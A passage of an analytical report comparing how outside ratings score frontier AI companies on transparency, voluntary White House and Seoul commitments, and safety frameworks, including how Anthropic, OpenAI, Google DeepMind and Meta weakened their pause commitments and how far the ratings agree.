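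Other companies have published the kinds of information that frontier developers withhold most. BigCode and its partners satisfied all 32 indicators on inputs in 2024, and IBM satisfied all 34 in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each satisfied no more than 3. No frontier developer disclosed what its flagship model had cost to build, while IBM gave an estimate of $10 million and Writer one of $7 million to $8 million.

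These examples may not be very persuasive to frontier developers. IBM and Writer mainly serve businesses, which have reasons to ask where a model's data came from, and competitors would learn less from a $10 million model than from a leading one. Frontier developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data and treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told the Stanford team that exact figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors reconstruct its methods. Companies may therefore not adopt even an easy disclosure practice if it puts them at a disadvantage.

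IBM's 95 points also reflect how well it answered the questions. The Stanford team supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the sample. (Stanford's center has partnerships with IBM and Google, which it discloses and says did not affect the scoring.)

Five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ended up close together in the middle of the table. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their average score fell from 49.6 in 2024 to 38.4 in 2025, and the spread of their scores fell from 6.2 to 5.1. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. That would produce convergence on a mediocre standard, though the stricter questions must explain part of the fall in the average.

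Fewer companies also seem to make the disclosures that require more work. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their model's risks, but only 5 had published tests for unintentional harms and 4 for deliberate misuse. In 2025, 9 of 13 listed the risks they had considered, 4 published risk evaluations when they released the model, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its evaluations.

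In late July 2026, Stanford CRFM's website still presented the December 2025 edition as its latest. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to find more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data. They aligned their new indicators with the EU's summary template, so companies could gain points just by complying with the law.

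## Scoring companies on promises made to the White House and at Seoul

AI companies can fairly object that they never agreed to the standards SaferAI, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute chose for grading them, but they can't say this about the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Outsiders have scored companies on both sets of promises, but the main studies show only how far apart companies were at one date, not whether they were converging. Companies also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which anyone can count over time. The number of published frameworks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by March 2025, and was still twelve in December 2025.

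### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the announcement, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks, partly through independent experts. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

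Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). xAI and Zhipu AI never signed, so studies of these commitments cover only four of the fixed set of six companies.

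The Seoul commitments were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text that sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024. The companies repeated all eight White House items in shortened form, and each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and give examples. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

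Nine of the sixteen had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, Zhipu AI and Mistral. Three days before the deadline, MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI were joining, which brought the number of signatories to twenty.

### An early comparison in October 2023

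Shortly before the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government published a list of 42 best practices for frontier developers. Six companies published their safety policies on the same day, at the government's request. *AI Safety Policies*, a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it might meet and 0 for each it failed to meet. At least two people checked each score.

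Anthropic came first with 82% of the 84 possible points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). According to the review, no company met more than 82% of the practices. This is slightly too generous, because a company could earn many of its points from practices it only might meet.

Anthropic scored highest on safety frameworks because it was the only one of the six companies that had published one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Anthropic lost most of its points on data, apparently because it misread a question about training data as one about users' data. All six companies met the standard for conducting safety research, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded it too loosely.

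### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on evidence published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text the companies had signed. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

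| Signed | Scores (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The average score was 53%, with a spread of 19 points. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them, so they disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators. If each disputed indicator is treated as a coin toss, as for Stanford's index, two companies' scores would have to differ by about 12 points to exceed the noise. The top four companies are within 10 points of each other, so their order means little.

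Early signatories scored much higher than late ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both of the 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They think the first group's business practices suited the commitments better from the start. Inflection's score supports that view, since the company signed in July 2023 with the leaders but scored like a September signatory.

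Membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates the companies better than the signing date does. The forum's six members averaged 74%, and the ten other companies averaged 41%. That gap accounts for three quarters of the total variance in the scores. Members earned credit on one indicator largely by belonging to the forum, but that indicator is worth only 3 points. The next table breaks the gap down by commitment, with averages calculated from the study's published scores.

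| Commitment | Forum members (%) | Other companies (%) | All sixteen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 81 | 54 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 75 | 43 | 55 |
| Information sharing | 83 | 35 | 53 |
| Testing for dangers (red-teaming) | 67 | 17 | 35 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50 | 27 | 35 |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 75 | 10 | 34 |
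| Security of model weights | 44 | 0 | 17 |

(One of the study's tables gives Palantir full marks for weight security, which would raise the last average to 23%. The text counts Palantir among the eleven companies with 0%, and the table above follows the text.)

The high scores for marking AI-generated content are misleading. Only eight of the sixteen companies make models that produce audio or images. The other eight got full credit because they had no such content to mark, which added 13 points to each of their overall scores.

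Companies did best on promises that also serve their business. All sixteen reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every danger on the White House's list, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic alone described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model. In the other scorecards, too, easy practices spread further than demanding ones. But effort doesn't fully explain the differences, because some signatories hardly develop models of their own and so need to do little to keep a promise to protect model weights.

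A zero also doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues' stronger complaint is that the commitments included no way for the public to check whether companies had kept them.

The scoring was also lenient where the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers did reject some of the companies' claims. Salesforce, for instance, cited its rewards for reporting flaws but did not say that they covered its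 AI systems.

#### A tempting comparison

The six companies in the Leverhulme review are also the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study. When the two are compared, the companies appear to have converged upward in just over a year, with their average score rising from 69% to 74% and the spread falling from 11.7 points to 6.3.

The comparison can't measure change because the two studies used different criteria. Meta's score rose most, from 48% to 67%. In 2023, it had lost most of its points on protecting model weights and on preventing and monitoring misuse. It scored 0% on protecting weights in the later study, which shows no visible improvement. But that commitment makes up only a tenth of the later score, and the White House list has no commitment on monitoring misuse.

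### The Seoul deadline

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the Seoul deadline. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

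Ten of the sixteen companies failed, but some of those ten had published a document. Meta and xAI had each done so by then, though xAI's was a draft. Most signatories therefore published something, which was the easiest part of the promise, but fewer met the requirements for what it should contain.

A company can publish a framework without following it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded how far the signatories it graded had implemented theirs. Anthropic and xAI said in the institute's survey that they had implemented most of their frameworks. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. xAI's answer may be accurate even though SaferAI gave its framework only 16%, because a company with few firm commitments has less to implement. SaferAI's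 study of the twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether companies had kept them.

### How many companies have a framework

The number of published frameworks is the only one of these measures with several dates.

| Date | Published frameworks |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 (Anthropic) |
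| August 2024 | At least 3 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| March 2025 | 12, counting xAI's draft |
| December 2025 | 12, the same companies |

The figure for August 2024 comes from METR's first comparison of these policies, which covered three companies and may have left out others. In an update the following March, METR (2025) added nine more: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Most of the growth therefore came in the months around the Seoul deadline. This timing is relevant to whether the leaders' example or the promise itself caused the growth.

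Between then and December 2025, no new company published a framework, though xAI replaced its draft with a final version. Eight of the twenty signatories still lacked a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as having published none: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection, Mistral, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two are partial cases. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

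The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, covered fewer companies. It found that four of the nine had no published framework: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The other five were already among METR's twelve. Z.ai and Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a framework and were more than a year late, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed the Seoul commitments.

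The count of twelve frameworks overstates coverage. It includes Naver, Magic and Cohere, whose models the institute doesn't consider important enough to grade, but leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, whose models it does consider important enough.

It will also be harder to tell why any new company publishes a framework. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. A company that publishes its first framework now may be obeying the law rather than responding to its competitors.

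### Having a document and having a strong one

To apply the test for upward convergence to this count, give a company 1 if it has published a framework and 0 if it hasn't. If $p$ is the share of companies with a framework, the average score is $p$ and the spread is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Among the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, the share with a safety framework rose from 5% in September 2023 to 60% in March 2025, but the group also became more divided. When each company is scored 1 for having a framework and 0 for not having one, the standard deviation rose from 0.22 to 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 reached when exactly half the companies have one.

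Among the fixed six companies, the number with a framework rose from one to five. The average rose from 0.17 to 0.83, and the spread was 0.37 at both dates. If Z.ai also published a framework, even a one-page document, the average would be 1 and the spread 0, which would count as perfect upward convergence on this measure.

Two of the existing frameworks show how much the measure leaves out. Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds models for businesses, both signed the Seoul commitments and count as having published a framework. In December 2025, METR checked which of nine common elements each framework contained.

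| Element | Anthropic | Cohere | Companies out of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Safeguards for released models | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capability | Yes | No | 7 |
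| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | No | 9 |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Procedure for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | 12 |

The two frameworks also deal with different dangers. Anthropic's covered AI that automates AI research, cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of its thresholds was the ability to substantially help a state with moderate resources develop such weapons. Cohere's framework is about malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. A business customer may well encounter these harms sooner than a weapons programme, but the Seoul text called for a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds and a promise to stop if the company couldn't stay below them. METR found neither thresholds nor halting conditions in Cohere's framework.

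The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Cohere could argue that its models are too weak to require a plan for halting them. If that is right, its framework also shouldn't count as evidence that frontier practices have spread.

Counting elements is better than counting documents but still crude. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have frameworks that contain all nine elements. The other six of the twelve frameworks contain between four (Cohere) and eight (Amazon). SaferAI's quality scores for the six complete frameworks still range from 18% to 34%, because METR checks whether a framework addresses a subject, not how firmly it commits the company.

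A framework can also change substantially after publication. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more starting with version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause unilaterally, but Anthropic still counts as one company with a framework, as it did in 2023.

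## How ratings recorded the weakening of pause commitments

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or deploying a model if its safeguards do not match the model's dangers. It is the most demanding promise in a safety framework, because a company that keeps it could lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made one, and by April 2026 all four had withdrawn it, softened it or made it depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute criticised them for this in the July 2026 edition of its ratings, but in the same edition it raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B−.

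### What the companies promised and when they changed it

| Date | Company | Position on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models when it can't comply with its own safety procedures |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Will develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or below, and deploy it only at "medium" or below |
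| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | "we would put on hold further deployment or development" |
| February 2025 | Meta | "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Will halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them |
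| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No promise to pause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Will delay a highly capable model only if it has a significant lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | Meta | "Develop with Mitigations" replaces "Stop" |

Google DeepMind's retreat is the easiest to follow because the wording of its pause commitment changed from "would" to "may" before the commitment was dropped. The company still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before it releases a model to the public. That may be why METR counted it in December 2025 among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, although the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to pause in the same version of the company's policy.

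Meta changed two rules at once. At its high threshold, which is one step below critical, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

OpenAI's change is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed critical after safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept a similar rule, but OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level, so the rule could change before it ever applies. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, so an extreme ability to change people's beliefs no longer triggers a limit there.

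### Clauses that depend on competitors

The 2025 framework also has a section on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds when other companies have already released similar ones. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

OpenAI set conditions on relaxing its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has acted this way and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is. Staying more protective requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the condition about overall risk has to be the main constraint.

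Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further. The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the previous version matched each capability level with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. It recommends much stronger measures for more capable models, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

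An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
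- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

("Highly capable" means, for now, that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one.)

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back most. The last promise commits Anthropic to adopting a competitor's better practice only if the burden is no greater than it was for the competitor, so the policy in effect limits the race to the top.

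On paper, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, and it expects that it will often lack enough information to tell.

Both arrangements seem to be lasting. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

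### Who moved first

Google DeepMind was the first to weaken the wording of its pause commitment, in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April, and Google DeepMind dropped its commitment in September. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment five months later, and Meta removed its "Stop" rule six weeks after Anthropic.

Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. Anyone who counts that warning as a condition on competitors would have to treat Anthropic as the first developer to set one. But the promise to pause remained in force until February 2026, and Anthropic had presented it as unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's work on such policies, described the protocols as ones "that we are unilaterally adopting"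 and the pause commitment as perhaps their most notable aspect.

This order matters for a claim in the July 2026 index, where one reviewer wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute's summary attributed this reviewer's claim to "reviewers" and applied it to the retreats of all four companies, and Axios attributed it to the panel.

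If the reviewer meant that Anthropic's retreat caused the others, the dates mostly contradict that. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had changed their texts long before, so only Meta's change could have been a response. Meta's new framework came six weeks later, which is not much time for a large revision that added loss of control as a risk, so Meta may have been working on it already. Google DeepMind did not restore its promise when it updated its framework in April 2026, but it had dropped that promise before Anthropic's retreat.

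The claim is more plausible as a statement about credibility. Anthropic had published the first safety framework, had the highest-rated one and had kept its promise in force longer than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. While that promise stood, critics could point to a frontier company willing to bind itself. They can no longer do that, and other companies now have a good precedent for refusing. The effect would be that companies make fewer promises in future, so the existing texts can't confirm or refute it.

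### A test of downward convergence

The table compares the promises over time by giving each of the fixed six companies 2 points for a firm promise to stop development, 1 for a promise that is discretionary or depends on competitors, and 0 for none. xAI and Z.ai score 0 at both dates. Z.ai has no framework. xAI's framework allows it to shut down a system in an emergency, but METR found no conditions in it for halting development.

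| | End of February 2025 | End of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Spread | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The average and the spread both fell, which is downward convergence. The companies that had made promises moved towards the two that never had.

A three-point scale is crude, and some of these scores are debatable. Anthropic's escape route might justify a 1 at the first date, and OpenAI's rule on halting might justify a 2 at the second. With both changes, the average still falls from 1.00 to 0.50, but the spread falls only from 0.82 to 0.76. The decline is therefore much clearer than the convergence. Among the four companies that had made promises, the spread did not fall (0.43 at the first date and 0.50 at the second), because their scores all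 dropped by similar amounts.

### The case for and against stopping alone

In version 3.0, Anthropic explains its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed doubt that one company could slow development without regulators.

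How good this argument is depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can switch to another company's model, so a lone pause may achieve little if equally capable models are available elsewhere. A company's own model escaping its control is different, because each developer adds a separate chance of disaster. Suppose four developers each run an independent 5% risk. If one stops, the chance of at least one disaster falls from

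$$1-0.95^4=18.5\%\quad\text{to}\quad 1-0.95^3=14.3\%$$

That reduction is worthwhile even though the others continue. It would disappear if the pause made the remaining companies more reckless, or if the company that paused would otherwise have found safety methods that the others then used. Anthropic is relying on something like the second possibility. This is reasonable but hard for outsiders to check, and it also favours Anthropic's commercial interests.

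Critics reply that a promise to stop alone was needed only for the case in which other developers continue. Anthropic removed the promise for that case even though it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment, and that some had concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Thezvi also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

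Two commitments in the new policy make it harder for Anthropic to proceed quietly, though neither requires it to stop. The company promises to say so when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the overall risk because of rivals' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance.

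Some reviewers in the July 2026 index shared SaferAI's concern that, once many companies have clauses that depend on what competitors do, a lapse by one can lower the standard for all. Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to avoid such a race to the bottom. OpenAI's requirement to keep its standard above a rival's is meant to prevent it, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help if all of them are careful.

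### Proposals to stop together

In 2026 the same companies began to endorse coordinated pauses. According to the Future of Life Institute's July report, Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, backed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. All of these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and no company offered to pause first.

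A coordinated pause would answer the objection that other developers would carry on, and it could reduce the risk far more than any one company could. But the proposals bind nobody until an agreement exists, so outsiders can't yet accuse a company of breaking one. Anthropic's 2023 promise applied from the day it was published, so outsiders could look at a model and its safeguards and ask whether Anthropic should have stopped.

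The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. These details determine whether conditional promises can work. If every developer would prefer a joint pause to a race, and keeps developing only for fear of pausing alone, reliable verification might be enough. If even one would rather continue while the others stop, an agreement also needs enforcement. Companies can sincerely support a joint pause in either case, so their statements don't show which case applies.

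The institute listed OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow development as a sign of progress. It also advised Anthropic to reverse its walk-back and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". The difference between supporting a future pause and promising one now therefore appears in the written findings but not in the grades.

### Why grades rose as promises weakened

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta received better grades for their safety frameworks in the first edition of the index after they removed their promises. Google DeepMind's score in this domain rose by 0.95 points in December 2025. Meta's grade rose from D+ to C− in July 2026, three months after it removed its promise.

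The main reason is probably that companies tend to weaken a promise in the same revision that adds other material. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covered manipulation for the first time. Meta's new framework promised a public report on preparedness with each major release and a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic added a great deal:

- It will publish a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.
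- About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.
- A public roadmap sets safety goals, against which Anthropic will grade its own progress.
- A separate compliance framework, which Anthropic last updated in March 2026, covers cyberattacks and manipulation. It counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as large-scale harm.

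Reviewers praised the level of detail, the officer responsible for the policy and the new outside reviews. These are improvements, and a reviewer who graded the whole document could fairly give it a higher mark. The institute's grading scale makes this more likely, because its criteria for a B and a C don't include whether the company would pause. A grade of B requires a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight, while a C describes a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance.

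The arithmetic of a composite grade does the rest. If $w_k$ is the weight a reviewer gives to part $k$ of a framework and $\Delta g_k$ is the change in that part's grade, the overall change is

$$\Delta G=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta g_k$$

In the invented example below, a reviewer weights the institute's four indicators equally and counts the promise to pause as a quarter of risk treatment.

| Part of the framework | Weight | Before | After |
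|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause | 1/16 | A (4.0) | F (0) |
| Rest of risk treatment | 3/16 | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Risk governance | 1/4 | C+ (2.3) | A− (3.7) |
| Risk identification | 1/4 | C+ (2.3) | B+ (3.3) |
| Risk analysis | 1/4 | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) |
| Whole framework | 1 | C+ (2.33) | B− (2.76) |

The framework loses 0.25 points if the pause commitment is dropped entirely, and better governance alone more than makes up for that. SaferAI's rating similarly gives little weight to halting development.

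Adding up the parts assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That is doubtful for a pause commitment, because it determines what happens when the other parts fail. A company can test its models carefully, find that one has crossed a threshold, report this honestly and have an outsider confirm that it followed its procedures. If its safeguards are still inadequate, this work protects the public only if the company stops or changes course.

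The rise in Anthropic's grade may also be partly noise. The grades are rounded down, so its score for the domain was between 2.3 and 2.7 in December and between 2.7 and 3.0 in July, a rise of at most 0.7 points. On the earlier assumptions about how much reviewers disagree, a single company's score in a single domain has to change by

$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{5}}=0.87$$

to exceed the noise. The grades therefore don't establish that Anthropic's framework improved overall. What they do show is that abandoning its best-known promise did not produce a visible fall.

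The institute put most of its evidence on pause wording under existential safety, the domain that compares companies' long-term strategies. Scores there did not reflect the retreat either, and the average for the fixed six rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60. A separate indicator for pause commitments would have made the change easier to see. The first edition had one, but the institute dropped it in July 2025, before Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta removed their promises to pause.

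## Whether the ratings agree with one another and with tests of the models

The ratings broadly agree on how the companies rank, and all those compared below put Anthropic first or second among frontier developers. They agree much less on whether companies are improving. Results from tests of the models match the policy grades only loosely. For instance, xAI's model did about as well as Google DeepMind's on three of four sets of safety tests in 2026, although xAI's policies earned far lower grades.

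### How far the rankings agree

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI rated five of the same companies. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they ordered the other three differently. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind third (1.76), followed by xAI (1.23) and Meta (1.06), while SaferAI ranked Meta third (22%), followed by Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%).

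Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two such orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between company $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\times 24}=0.70$$

Chance alone would produce at least this much agreement with the Future of Life Institute's ranking about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders of five companies would match it that well.

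A third rating from the same month comes from the website AI Lab Watch, where Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on what they were doing to avert an existential catastrophe. Its standards were even harsher than SaferAI's. On planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. On preparing to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers, Google DeepMind got 5%, Anthropic 3% and the other five 0%. xAI did well in one category, sharing information about risks, where its 28% was close to OpenAI's 32% and more than double Google DeepMind's 13%.

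AI Lab Watch can't show a trend. According to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch when replacing an older scorecard, so the two versions aren't comparable. Stein-Perlman then stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of ratings that cover enough of the same companies. For AI Lab Watch, it uses the unweighted average of four categories: preventing misuse, protecting model weights, sharing risk information and planning. "White House" means the scores for how well companies kept their 2023 promises to the White House.

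| Pair of ratings | Dates | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 6 | 0.93 |
| Future of Life Institute and Stanford | December 2025 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Future of Life Institute and SaferAI | July 2025 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Future of Life Institute and White House | End of 2024 | 4 | 0.40 |
| SaferAI and White House | About a year apart | 8 | 0.86 |
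| SaferAI and Stanford | Around December 2025 | 6 | 0.54 |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Stanford and White House | About a year apart | 6 | −0.26 |

Only three of the eight correlations (0.93, 0.86 and 0.71) are high enough to occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Single companies also change the correlations a lot. The only negative one is due to IBM, which ranked first on transparency and last of the six on the White House promises. Without IBM, that correlation becomes +0.31. Leaving out xAI, which the Future of Life Institute ranked fourth and Stanford ranked last, raises the correlation between those two ratings from 0.71 to 0.89.

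The University of California, Berkeley, published another assessment in April 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the assessment measured Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It found varying levels of alignment with those practices and called for better documentation and controls, including in risk assessment and in managing models after release. eWeek's account has no scores or ranking, so the assessment can't go into the table. Its findings are consistent with the other ratings, but "varying levels" is too vague to show that they agree.

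Testing for convergence requires ratings that agree on how developers have changed, which is harder than agreeing on how they rank. The Future of Life Institute and Stanford both rated four frontier developers in 2024 and again in December 2025.

| | Future of Life Institute, Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Stanford, May 2024 | Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 49 | 35 |
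| Google DeepMind / Google | 1.55 | 2.08 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 60 | 31 |

All four companies rose in one rating and fell in the other. Perhaps their safety practices improved while their openness declined, since Stanford's index mostly covers how companies build and distribute models. But both bodies rewrote many of their questions between editions, and those changes alone could have produced opposite trends. Either rating on its own could therefore mislead a reader about the direction of change.

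### Shared inputs

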